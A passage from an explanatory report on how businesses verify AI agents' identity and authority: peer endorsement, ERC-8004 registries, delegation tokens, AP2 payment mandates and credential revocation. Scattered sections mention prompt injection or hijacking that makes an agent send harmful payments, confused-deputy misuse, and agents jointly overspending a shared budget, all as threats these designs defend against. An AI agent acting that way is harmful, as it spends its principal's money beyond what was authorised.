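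The software gives every participant a capacity, which is highest for the seed and falls with each step away from it. A participant uses one unit of capacity to be accepted itself and can pass the rest to those it has endorsed. The software looks for the way of passing on capacity that gets the most participants accepted, which is a maximum-flow problem.

In this example, the freight company has a capacity of 5, its two contacts (the packaging firm and the broker) have 2 each, and participants one step further away have 1 each. The freight company uses one unit and passes two to each contact. Each contact uses one and has one left. The packaging firm has endorsed only the retailer, while the broker has endorsed the retailer, a tailor and a toyshop. If the broker sent its spare unit to the retailer, the packaging firm's would go unused. The software therefore sends the packaging firm's unit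 to the retailer and the broker's to either the tailor or the toyshop, which makes five accepted participants in total.

The tailor and the toyshop have the same endorsement, but one of them is not accepted, only because of the order in which the software searched. This is a real drawback, and a broker who knows a hundred honest firms would find it absurd. People still study the method because the limit that causes this also prevents the broker from getting a hundred fake firms accepted.

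A firm with different contacts would get a different answer, so the retailer has no single rating to show everyone. Each relying party also needs enough of the endorsement records to do the calculation itself.

### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Peer endorsement works only if one firm's software can read another firm's endorsements. Many agent projects use two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes technical standards for the web.

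A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name in a standard format that software can use to find its holder's public keys. There are many types, called methods. In did:key, the name is an encoded public key, so anyone can make one without asking permission. In did:web, the retailer's name would be did:web:lampshop.example, and the freight company's software would fetch the retailer's keys from its website. did:web therefore depends on domain names and, for a secure connection, on the certificate authorities that browsers accept.

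A verifiable credential is a signed statement in a standard format, with an issuer, one or more claims and usually a subject. The broker could issue one stating that the retailer paid twelve invoices on time. The retailer's agent would keep it and present it to the freight company, which could check the broker's signature.

But a fraudster can generate a did:key in a fraction of a second and sign an identical statement about himself. The two standards don't include a list of acceptable issuers, so they give the freight company no reason to prefer the broker. A government, a certificate authority, a trading partner or the retailer itself can issue verifiable credentials. The file format is the same whether the freight company accepts them only from one government register, which makes a hierarchy, or from its twenty regular partners, which makes a peer network.

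In some cases the right issuer is obvious. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses verifiable credentials to limit what an agent may spend for its user. As with the retailer's 5,000-dollar limit, someone entitled to commit the money has to sign the credential.

### ERC-8004's three registries

The largest attempt at peer endorsement for agents runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for three public registries of agents' identity, reputation and validation. The identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 identity registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September, though most registrations in an earlier study were placeholders.

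Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an agent to the Identity Registry. The owner receives a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent and where to reach it. Only the owner, or an operator the owner appoints, can change the link. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, acknowledges that the registry can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

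The owner can also sell the token. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a sale clears the wallet address where the agent receives payments but not the agent's reviews. Singh (2026) warns in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, that a buyer gets the reputation along with the identity. The freight company could be reading reviews about bills that a previous owner paid.

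The Reputation Registry holds the reviews. Any account on the blockchain can write one, except the accounts of the agent's owner and operators. A feedback record contains:

- the reviewer's address and the agent's number;
- a value, which can be negative, and its number of decimal places;
- up to two tags showing what the value measures;
- optionally, the address of the service under review, and a link to a longer file with a digest of its contents.

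The longer file can include proof of payment, which would show the freight company that the reviewer had at least paid for something. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the registry marks it as withdrawn and never deletes it. Anyone can attach a response, such as evidence of a refund.

The values don't share a scale. In the examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 9977 with two decimal places is an uptime of 99.77%, while 560 could be a response time in milliseconds or revenue in dollars. Averaging these would produce a meaningless number.

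Both drafts above required the agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. This would have prevented strangers from leaving reviews, but an agent could have avoided bad ones by authorising only friendly clients. Singh's description of the deployed version doesn't include this step.

The Validation Registry is for work too important to judge by reviews. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and supplies a link to the work, and only that validator can answer, with a value from 0 to 100. The validator might put up a deposit, which it loses if it lies, and then run the task again. Because the agent's side picks the validator, the freight company still has to judge whether the validator is reliable. Singh reports that the registry's developers withdrew it for rework, and it isn't part of the official deployment.

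ERC-8004 has no official overall score, either. Singh traces this to an early discussion in which participants argued that a single number would encourage monopoly and cheating. A reader who wants a summary must specify whose reviews to include, according to the notes to a software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*. The infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) calculates a rating for its own website from reviews that have not been withdrawn, fall between 0 and 100, and have a tag resembling a score. Another website could reasonably choose other rules and rate the same agent differently. The freight company has much more data than a GnuPG user, but it must also decide whose judgement to trust.

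It isn't clear how many of the reviewers are themselves agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely reviewed one another. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts, though agents could be using some of these.

### What peers can and can't vouch for

The strongest reason to use peers is that they have seen the agent at work, while a certificate authority usually checks the agent before it has done anything. The broker knows whether the retailer's agent paid on time and sent the right paperwork, which is much closer to what the freight company wants to know.

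Peer endorsement also doesn't require a central authority's approval. A sole trader whom the Agent Name Service would reject can still collect endorsements from satisfied customers. Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), an Internet-Draft, explains that the web of trust was meant for grassroots activists who may not want to trust a central authority. Each user chooses whom to trust at the start, so nobody can disconnect a participant from the entire network with one decision. If the freight company has had a bad experience, it can require more endorsements without persuading anyone else to change their rules.

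Peer endorsement makes it hard for newcomers to get started. The retailer's new agent has no endorsements, so cautious firms won't deal with it, and it therefore doesn't get any. Krishanamachari and Rajesh address this by giving newcomers a starting score. However, a score high enough to help an honest newcomer also helps a cheat who has just abandoned an identity with a bad reputation. Krishanamachari and Rajesh try to reduce the damage by letting a new identity's influence grow gradually.

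Some peer endorsement schemes also assume that trust passes along a chain. I find this the hardest step to accept, because an agent can be good at its job and bad at judging others. A broker may be excellent at customs forms but hopeless at spotting firms that don't pay. GnuPG avoids the assumption by making users rate every signer themselves, which makes it laborious. EigenTrust relies on it. An agent that delivers good packaging gets a higher score, and its opinions of other agents then carry more weight.

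Endorsing an agent also costs little, and a peer that does it carelessly may lose nothing, whereas browsers can stop trusting a careless certificate authority. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating an ERC-8004 reputation at under six cents, even on the most expensive of the three blockchains they studied.

Public reviews also reveal business relationships. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal to extend ERC-8004, points out that every review permanently records who dealt with whom. A competitor could use the registry to identify the retailer's carriers. PGP users can keep their signatures private, but then strangers can't use them.

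Finally, peers don't know what the agent is allowed to do. Twelve firms can honestly report that agent 17 paid its bills without knowing that the retailer cut its limit to 1,000 dollars this morning. A developer of a payment tool described reaching the same conclusion in *ERC-8004*, the standard's discussion thread. The tool uses ERC-8004 to identify an agent, and a separate program under the owner's control decides what the agent may spend. Even with good endorsements, agent 17 also needs a credential from the retailer.

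### PGP's record

PGP has offered the public a system of peer endorsement for more than thirty years, but most people have never used it. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich et al., 2011) examined the signatures on roughly 2.7 million public PGP keys. The largest group in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures had about 45,000 keys. Many of the rest were probably abandoned, so the share among active users would have been higher, but even active users often had no chain of signatures leading to a stranger's key.

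Part of the trouble was that PGP was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP, and most of them failed. The difference between trust and validity still confuses people. In *How to setup trust?*, a late 2025 thread on GnuPG's mailing list, someone asked about the difference and was told, contrary to the manual, that trust is PGP's concept of validity.

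Endorsements were easy to make, which eventually did harm as well. In 2019, attackers attached tens of thousands of junk signatures to the public keys of two well-known developers, one of them Kahn Gillmor. Anyone who downloaded those keys risked freezing their copy of GnuPG. GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from public key servers unless the user changes a setting. As a result, the web of trust no longer spreads through those servers by default.

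Peer endorsement has lasted longer in groups whose members have a reason to check one another. Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, has long required new developers to have existing developers sign their keys, often in person at conferences. The group is small, its members work together for years, and a bad signature could let an attacker put malicious code on many computers.

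Agents can avoid much of what defeated Whitten and Tygar's volunteers, because an agent won't get bored of signing keys and can calculate a key's validity without understanding the manual. But someone still has to find out whether a key belongs to a real lamp shop. Debian's developers make that kind of check by travelling to meet each other, which a freight company can't do if it wants to hire out a truck this afternoon.

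## How does authority pass from a person to an agent and on to other agents?

Once the freight company knows that agent 17 belongs to the retailer, it still has to find out what the retailer allows agent 17 to do. This gets harder when agent 17 hands part of the job to another company's agent. Suppose the retailer's manager lets agent 17 spend up to 5,000 dollars. The lamps can't leave the port until someone pays storage fees and import duty, so agent 17 authorises the freight company's booking agent to pay both on the retailer's account. The booking agent has little information about customs, so it passes the duty payment on to a customs broker's agent. The customs office receives a payment instruction from an agent the retailer has never heard of and has to decide whether the retailer authorised it.

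### Authority can shrink but not grow

The usual rule is attenuation, which means that an agent may pass on some or all of its authority but never more than it has. Whoever checks the last agent in a chain therefore counts only what all the grants have in common. If the grants are G1 to Gn, then:

effective permissions = G1 ∩ G2 ∩ … ∩ Gn

The symbol ∩ (intersection) keeps only what appears on both sides of it, so the spending limit is the lowest in the chain and the authority ends on the chain's earliest expiry date.

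| Grant | Permitted actions | Limit per payment | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer to agent 17 | Buy goods, book transport, pay port fees, pay duty | $5,000 | Friday, 18:00 |
| Agent 17 to booking agent | Book transport, pay port fees, pay duty | $1,200 | Thursday, 12:00 |
| Booking agent to broker's agent | Pay duty, issue refunds | $2,000 | The following Monday |
| **Result for the broker's agent** | Pay duty | $1,200 | Thursday, 12:00 |

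The booking agent tried to pass on authority to spend 2,000 dollars and issue refunds, neither of which it had. Designs differ in how they treat the excess. *InterSAGE* (2026), a preprint proposing an agent protocol, computes the intersection of the grants and checks the signatures, so the broker's agent could still pay 900 dollars in duty. *AgentCap* (2026), another preprint, treats any request for wider authority as malformed. The third grant would then be invalid and the lamps would stay at the port, but somebody would notice that the booking agent had exceeded its authority.

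AgentCap's verifier works backwards from the last agent. For each grant of authority, it checks the delegator's signature, compares the grant with a copy of the limits the delegator had when it made the grant, and makes sure that nobody has withdrawn the grant. It repeats these checks on every request, even if it has already found the chain valid. The rules can also specify which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. With a maximum depth of one, the booking agent couldn't have involved the broker.

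Attenuation lets an agent narrow the authority it passes on but doesn't require it to, so the chain is still valid if agent 17 passes on its full 5,000 dollars. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often delegate without narrowing their authority. For example, an agent that only has to summarise a document shouldn't inherit permission to edit it. An agent can also be tricked into using its genuine authority for someone else's benefit, a problem known as the confused deputy.

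### When separate limits exceed a shared budget

Suppose the retailer meant to limit total spending to 5,000 dollars. Agent 17 gives the booking agent and a packing agent limits of 3,000 dollars each. Both grants are smaller than 5,000 dollars, so both chains pass every check above. If both agents spend their full limits, the retailer pays 6,000 dollars.

The preprint *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that independent checks can't prevent agents from jointly exceeding a shared budget. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6. Each agent checks its own spending correctly, but neither can see the other's, so together they spend 12.

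*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates such spending. Every purchase was within its own limit, but the combined exposure exceeded the owner's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that tolerance. When the software also checked a shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance. Exposure settled at about 48% of the tolerance because the software set aside a pessimistic amount for each purchase. The 2.4 figure depends on the simulation's settings, but checks on single purchases don't account for the running total under any settings.

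One solution is a central ledger that approves each payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a version from ChainIT, the identity company where they work. The ledger reserves the money before authorising the payment, so two requests that arrive together can't both claim the last 3,000 dollars. The agents have to be able to reach the ledger every time they spend.

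The other solution is to divide the money in advance. Agent 17 could give the booking agent and the packing agent 2,000 dollars each and keep 1,000. Nobody needs a ledger, but if port charges come to 2,100 dollars, the booking agent can't borrow from the packing agent's unused share. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, divides budgets this way by deducting a helper's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 5,000 dollars could "give" a helper minus 1,000 and end up with 6,000. The developers fixed this in the next release.

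A spending limit in a signed token doesn't cap what several agents spend together. The preprint *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two agents can hold the same narrow permission even when only one of them may use the last unit of a shared budget. Its example is *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol whose tokens carry a dollar ceiling. The ceiling applies to each token separately, so the software running the agents has to track the total.

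### Naming both the user and the agent

The manager also needs a way to make the first grant. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose one based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that adds logins to OAuth. The manager logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other websites, and registers agent 17 there. Agent 17 then works with three tokens:

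- The user's ID token comes from the provider and identifies the manager.
- The agent-ID token identifies agent 17 and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the manager signs, authorises agent 17 to act and can include limits and an expiry date. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their digests.

Because of these references, a thief can't attach the manager's delegation token to a different agent's ID. Unlike when an agent logs in with the manager's password, the freight company can see who gave the authority and which agent received it.

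The manager will probably describe the limits in ordinary English, such as "arrange the transport but stay out of payroll". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate this into formal rules, which the manager reviews and ordinary software enforces. They prefer rules about resources, such as files and accounts, to rules about tasks. Software can easily check whether a file is in the payroll folder, but deciding whether an action counts as "arranging the transport" requires interpretation. If a rule blocks access to the folder, an attacker who deceives agent 17 still can't use the agent to open payroll. The translation is the weak point, because the manager might approve a faulty rule without noticing.

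Agents can have a similar exchange with each other. The booking agent would reply to agent 17's instructions with its own reading of them, for example "pay port fees and duty, up to 1,200 dollars, until Thursday noon". Agent 17 or the manager would approve that reading, and both companies would have a record of it. The freight company's systems would still have to enforce the limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party's reliability can become a critical point of failure.

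They also connect the idea to the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business can be bound by an order it never authorised if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had authority. A signed delegation would let the freight company check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances, although it is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents. The framework is an untested proposal, and it could reduce privacy because the OpenID provider could see which services agent 17 uses and build a profile of the retailer's business.

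*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an October white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a simpler way to name both parties. A single OAuth access token has one field for the user, called "sub" (subject), and another for the agent, often called "act" (actor). The manager's name would go in the first and agent 17's in the second.

### Asking a server or narrowing the token offline

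Agent 17 now needs to pass a smaller permission to the booking agent. Under OAuth's Token Exchange standard, it sends the retailer's authorisation server a request for a new token with a lower limit. Every delegation goes through the server, which can refuse it, but this makes each delegation slower, and delegation fails if the server is down.

*AIP* also objects that each organisation has its own authorisation server, whose tokens outsiders can't verify unless the organisations have arranged this beforehand. Its claim that an exchanged token has no record of the earlier chain is too strong. The standard, RFC 8693, lets the server nest the names of earlier agents inside the "act" field, but services may treat those names only as history, not as a reason to grant access.

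Macaroons avoid the server when an agent delegates. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced these tokens in 2014. They use a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key or work back from the tag to the key. The retailer's server and agent 17 would calculate:

tag 0 = HMAC(server's secret, "order 881")

tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "at most 5,000 dollars")

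tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "at most 1,200 dollars, for port fees and duty")

The server computes the first two tags and gives agent 17 the text with tag 1. Agent 17 adds its own restriction, computes tag 2 without contacting anyone, and gives the booking agent all the text but only tag 2. The booking agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove agent 17's because it would need tag 1 to do so. To check the macaroon, the server starts from its secret, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the final tag.

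Only someone with the secret can do this check. Anyone with the secret can also create new macaroons, so the retailer won't share it with the port, and the port has to ask the retailer's server to do the check. The preprint *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons because contacting an identity server at every step creates a bottleneck. In its design, the final service still checks the token with that server.

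Biscuits, a newer format, solve this with public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains that each Biscuit contains a sequence of signed blocks that a service can check offline. The holder also receives a one-time private key for signing the next block. When agent 17 adds a restriction, it generates a new one-time key and passes on the new key but not the old one, so the booking agent can't replace agent 17's block with a more permissive version.

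| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | The authorisation server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Server needed to delegate | Yes | No | No |
| Who can check it | Services that accept that server | Whoever has the secret, or asks its owner | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| When the issuer learns of a delegation | Immediately | When someone checks the token | Perhaps never |

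The last row shows a drawback of working offline that makes delegations harder to withdraw. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the port's software also has to be able to interpret the restrictions. If it doesn't recognise "for port fees and duty", it should refuse the macaroon, because a macaroon is valid only if every restriction holds. That is safer than Sharif's certificate fields for agents, which are skipped by software that isn't built to read them.

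Choosing the restrictions may be the hardest part. An instruction such as "Get the lamps out of the port" doesn't specify which permissions the job requires, and *CAPMAS* argues that no system can always derive the smallest sufficient set from ordinary language. It instead searches for restrictions that match the request. If the search returns a limit of 5,000 dollars when 1,200 would do, the token will still enforce the higher limit.

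### AP2's signed purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent needs two signed documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

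Suppose the manager wants agent 17 to buy more lamps overnight:

1. The manager reads the conditions on a screen that no language model controls. They might be forty cartons of brass or steel lamps, from either of two suppliers, for up to 5,000 dollars. The manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates, which include agent 17's public key.
2. Agent 17 fills a cart, and the supplier signs the cart's contents and prices.
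3. Agent 17 signs closed mandates that contain a digest of this cart.
4. The company that supplies the payment details checks the Payment Mandates against the manager's conditions, and the supplier checks the Checkout Mandates. If everything matches, the sale goes ahead and agent 17 gets signed receipts.

A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without agent 17's private key. If the supplier changes a price afterwards, the digest no longer matches. Ordinary code must do the checking, so agent 17 can't persuade anyone to accept 5,100 dollars.

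AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the conditions on suppliers and goods. Under a condition for forty cartons of brass or steel, the agent could buy twenty-five of one and fifteen of the other, but not forty of each. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds conditions on the amount and the payee, and allows a total budget for mandates the agent may use repeatedly.

Open mandates are vulnerable to reuse. If agent 17 showed the same ones to both suppliers at once, it could spend 10,000 dollars. AP2 forbids an agent to present them again unless it has received a rejection, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent won't follow the rule. Preventing reuse would require another party, such as the company supplying the payment details, to keep a record of used mandates.

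*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a preprint, reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's sample Python code for version 0.2.0. It confirmed one on a running merchant server, which answered a client that had never logged in, and found the others by analysing the code. One of those others is that nothing enforces the condition on who receives the money. The preprint attributes this to the specification, but version 0.2 of the specification requires the payment side to check every condition in an open mandate, so the fault may lie at least partly in the code. Flaws in sample code don't prove that live payment services have them, but a company that copied the code could be failing to check a signed restriction.

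AP2 covers the step from the manager to agent 17. Its designers say one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current version leaves this out.

### Should the delegating company sign too?

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, an August preprint by the independent researchers Liu and Yu (2026), examines the step AP2 leaves out. It deals with investigations after something has gone wrong. If the retailer disputes a payment, an investigator will want to know which company released the instruction and whether the retailer agreed to that company's involvement.

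The company running an agent has its server sign a digest of whatever the agent releases, using a key the agent can't access. If a prompt injection makes the agent send a harmful payment instruction, the server signs that too, so the signature helps an investigator later but doesn't stop the payment.

For the second question, Liu and Yu compare three ways to record who delegated to whom.

In a signed list, each record includes a digest of the previous record, and the company that received the job signs the new record. If someone edits a record later, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

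A Merkle chain replaces that digest with one computed from all the earlier records. The software hashes the records, then combines the results in pairs until a single digest is left. An agent can then prove that one ancestor belongs to the chain without showing the rest. Again, only the receiving company signs.

In a co-signed graph, two companies both sign whenever one passes a job to the other. Liu and Yu call the graph a DAG (directed acyclic graph), a diagram whose arrows never lead back to their starting point.

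Suppose a thief steals the freight company's key. He computes the digest of one of agent 17's records, writes a false record of agent 17 hiring the booking agent to pay 4,900 dollars to his account, and signs it with the stolen key. Neither design requires the retailer's agreement, so the false record passes in both. In the signed list, its digest and signature are valid. In the Merkle chain, the thief recomputes the combined digest from records he can see.

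The co-signed graph would also need the retailer's signature. That signature covers a digest of the retailer's own record and almost everything in the new one, including the output's digest, the expiry date and a random number. The thief therefore can't reuse a signature from an earlier job. Liu and Yu prove that his chance of success is negligible as long as the signature scheme and the hash function are secure. He always succeeds against the other two designs.

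| Whose key the thief has | What he tries | List and Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving company's | Claim a delegation that never happened | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delegating company's | Change its record after the other company has referred to it | Fails | Fails |
| One company's | Rewrite the later records within that company | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both companies' | Invent a delegation between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

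A thief with both keys can produce both signatures. The result is identical to one from two honest companies, and no third party has signed anything that could contradict it. Two dishonest companies could do the same without any theft.

Liu and Yu also tested whether their software follows its own rules when all the keys are safe. They made 27,000 invalid records, for example by removing an agent from the middle of a chain or moving a record into a different chain. The software rejected all of them. Liu and Yu present this as a check for programming errors, not as an estimate of how secure the designs are.

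In each of 30 tasks, one agent found another, which called a tool and wrote an answer with a language model. All 30 co-signed chains passed. The signed list accepted a false claim made with only the receiving company's key, but the co-signed graph rejected it.

| Method | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| No records | 770.8 ms |
| Signed list | 826.2 ms |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms |

The signed list requires less work than the co-signed graph but took longer, so some of these differences are probably chance variation. The language model alone took about 681 milliseconds. Issuing a co-signed record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, which is a better guide to the added time. In another test, on three Amazon cloud machines in separate zones, issuing took 3.7 milliseconds and checking took 5.0, and all 1,000 valid chains passed. That test left out the usual connection encryption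 and the language model, and neither test involved separate organisations.

For most tasks, the bigger drawback is that the retailer's signing server has to be online whenever agent 17 hires another company's agent. If the server refuses or doesn't answer in time, the delegation fails. The server also has to reject requests that agent 17 never made, because otherwise the thief could get a signature by sending a request.

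Liu and Yu's result applies when the only evidence for a delegation comes from the agent that claims to have received it. It doesn't apply to AgentCap, where the delegating agent signs each grant, so the freight company's key wouldn't be enough to forge one from the retailer.

### Delegation in hierarchies and peer networks

Every chain of grants has to start with a key that the relying party accepts as the principal's. A certificate authority can confirm that a key belongs to lampshop.example, or the packaging firm and the insurer can vouch for it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, likewise lists keys and trust anchors among the things that must exist before anyone signs a mandate. Once the relying party has accepted the retailer's key, the same rules for passing on authority can apply whether a certificate authority or peers vouched for it.

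A CA's certificate usually proves identity, not permission. Blackburn and colleagues also separate the two in ChainIT's design, where an agent's registration identifies it and a separate record lists what it may do. Sharif's certificates do list permitted actions, but the retailer would need a new certificate whenever it changed the list. Agent 17 also can't pass its permissions on by issuing the booking agent a certificate, because its own certificate doesn't allow it to issue others. X.509 has an exception, the proxy certificate, which lets an ordinary certificate holder sign a short-lived certificate for a program acting on its behalf. Scientific computing networks have used proxy certificates, but much ordinary software rejects them by default.

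A peer's endorsement doesn't grant any authority either. Several endorsements usually count for more than one, but a chain of grants can never carry more authority than its first grant. If software treated endorsements as grants, an agent could gain spending power by collecting endorsements. Endorsements are more useful when agent 17 is choosing a booking agent, because the broker may know which booking agents lose cargo.

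Shared budgets are easier to manage with a central server. A company that already runs an authorisation server can add a ledger to it. Peers who don't share a server have to agree on someone to keep the ledger, or divide the money in advance and accept that some of it will sit unused.

Liu and Yu's co-signed graph doesn't need a central server to approve delegations, but someone has to control the list of accepted companies. If anyone can join, an attacker can register two companies and have one hire the other, with valid signatures from both. The attacker couldn't spend the retailer's money this way, but could give a new agent a long record of jobs that never took place.

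## How quickly can a credential be withdrawn?

Every grant in a delegation chain should have an expiry date, but the retailer may need to stop agent 17 sooner, for example if someone steals its key or hijacks it. The issuer can revoke the credential, but it can't delete the copies that other companies hold, and its signature on them will still verify. Revocation therefore works only if relying parties find out about it.

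### Lists, status checks and short lifetimes

The oldest method is a certificate revocation list. The CA gives every certificate a serial number and publishes a signed list of the numbers of revoked certificates. The freight company downloads the list and looks up agent 17's certificate in its copy, which may be out of date. On the web, CA/Browser Forum (2023) rules require a new list within 24 hours of a revocation, and otherwise every four or seven days. *CRL Issuance Frequency for non-published CRLs* (Gable, 2022) quotes a rule that lets a list stay valid for up to ten days. A relying party that uses each copy until it expires could accept a revoked certificate for more than a week.

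With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the freight company asks the CA's server about one certificate and gets a signed answer. OAuth has a similar check for tokens, called introspection. The answer can be fresh, but the server has to be working. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agent tokens, describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible if relying parties check tokens purely offline. Checking online adds a delay, which can grow with the number of delegations.

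Verifiable credentials can use a status list. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a long row of zeros and ones, and changes a 0 to a 1 to revoke it. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard requires at least 131,072 positions. Because the freight company downloads the whole row, the issuer can't tell which credential the company is checking.

The last option is to issue credentials that expire within minutes or hours. The freight company then only has to check the expiry time, but agent 17 has to keep contacting the issuer for new credentials. *AIP*, the identity protocol whose tokens carry a dollar ceiling, relies on lifetimes of under an hour and leaves revocation to a later version.

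| Method | Who must be online | How old the information can be | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Whoever hosts the list, when the relying party needs a new copy | Up to ten days under the web's rules | The relying party chooses |
| Online status check | The issuer's server, at each new check | Seconds, or longer if the relying party reuses answers | The relying party chooses |
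| Status list | Whoever hosts the list, when the relying party needs a new copy | As long as the relying party keeps its copy | The relying party chooses |
| Short-lived credential | The issuer, when the agent renews | The credential's full lifetime | Refuse an expired credential |

If the freight company accepts a credential when it can't get an answer about its status, a thief who can interfere with the company's connection can block the check and keep using the credential. If it refuses, anyone who takes down the status server can stop honest agents from working. The company could decide by what is at stake, answering price enquiries without a status check but refusing to send a truck without one.

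*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a preprint, describes broker software that controls agents' access to cloud systems. The broker checks for revocations every five seconds and refuses all requests once its stored revocation information expires. In its designers' tests, revocations took effect in 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most.

### Why the web moved to shorter lifetimes

Web browsers mostly skipped OCSP checks or accepted the certificate when no answer came. *The Slow Death of OCSP*, a newsletter article reposted on the forum of the free CA Let's Encrypt, concludes that the checks made nobody safer, even though Let's Encrypt was answering about 12 billion requests a day. The requests also let CAs record which websites people visited, as heise online's *Schedule published* explains.

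A website could avoid this by fetching the CA's answer itself and telling browsers to require it. But the site would then go down if the CA's server stayed down for long enough, and according to Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, few site operators wanted to take that risk. Since March 2024, the CA/Browser Forum's rules have made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory for all but short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt scheduled the shutdown of its OCSP servers for 6 August 2025 (*Ending OCSP Support in 2025*). Lists work better when browsers fetch them ahead of time. Firefox loads revocation data in advance, so a CA's outage doesn't interrupt the check (Mozilla, 2022).

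The forum has also cut certificate lifetimes. In April 2025, 25 CAs voted for the cuts, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the new lifetimes, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* also limits how old a check of domain control can be when a CA issues a certificate.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
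|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The limits on certificate lifetime and on reuse of domain checks add up, so under the 200-day rules a certificate on its last day may depend on a check that the CA made 400 days earlier. The domain could have changed hands since. From March 2029, the maximum gap will be 57 days.

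CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the reasons for the change. Status services are often slow or unavailable, and CAs have not consistently revoked certificates on time, even when the rules require it within 24 hours. But relying parties enforce expiry dates very reliably. Entrust's *Short Lived Certificates Finally Approved* (2023) notes that a CA doesn't have to revoke a short-lived certificate. Since March 2026, a certificate has counted as short-lived only if it lasts at most seven days.

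These rules apply to publicly trusted certificates for web servers. In the Agent Name Service, they cover the certificate for an agent's web address but not its identity certificate, which comes from a private CA.

### How much harm fits into the delay

Suppose an attacker takes over agent 17 and makes r harmful calls a second. The harm then depends on three periods:

- the detection delay, D, from the takeover until somebody decides to revoke;
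- the propagation delay, P, from that decision until the relying party learns of it;
- the remaining accepted lifetime, L, during which the relying party still accepts the credential.

The attacker can act only during these periods, so:

harmful actions ≤ r × (D + P + L)

A relying party that acts on revocations immediately has an L of zero. One that never checks for revocations doesn't wait to learn of them, so P is zero and L is the time left until the credential expires. Suppose agent 17 has a new five-minute token, the retailer notices the takeover immediately, and the freight company never checks for revocations. At 100 calls a second, the limit is 100 × 300 = 30,000 calls.

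| Credential and check | D | P | L | Most harmful calls at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token, no status check | 0 | 0 | 300 s | 30,000 |
| Five-minute token, revocation takes effect in 5.2 seconds | 0 | 5.2 s | 0 | 520 |
| Five-minute token, no status check, detection after an hour | 3,600 s | 0 | 300 s | 390,000 |
| 47-day certificate, no status check | 0 | 0 | 4,060,800 s | About 406 million |

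The third row covers an attacker who can keep renewing the token until the retailer notices. Against that attacker, cutting the token's life from five minutes to one would prevent only 24,000 of the 390,000 calls. Noticing sooner would prevent far more. Short lifetimes work best against an attacker who has copied a token but can't renew it.

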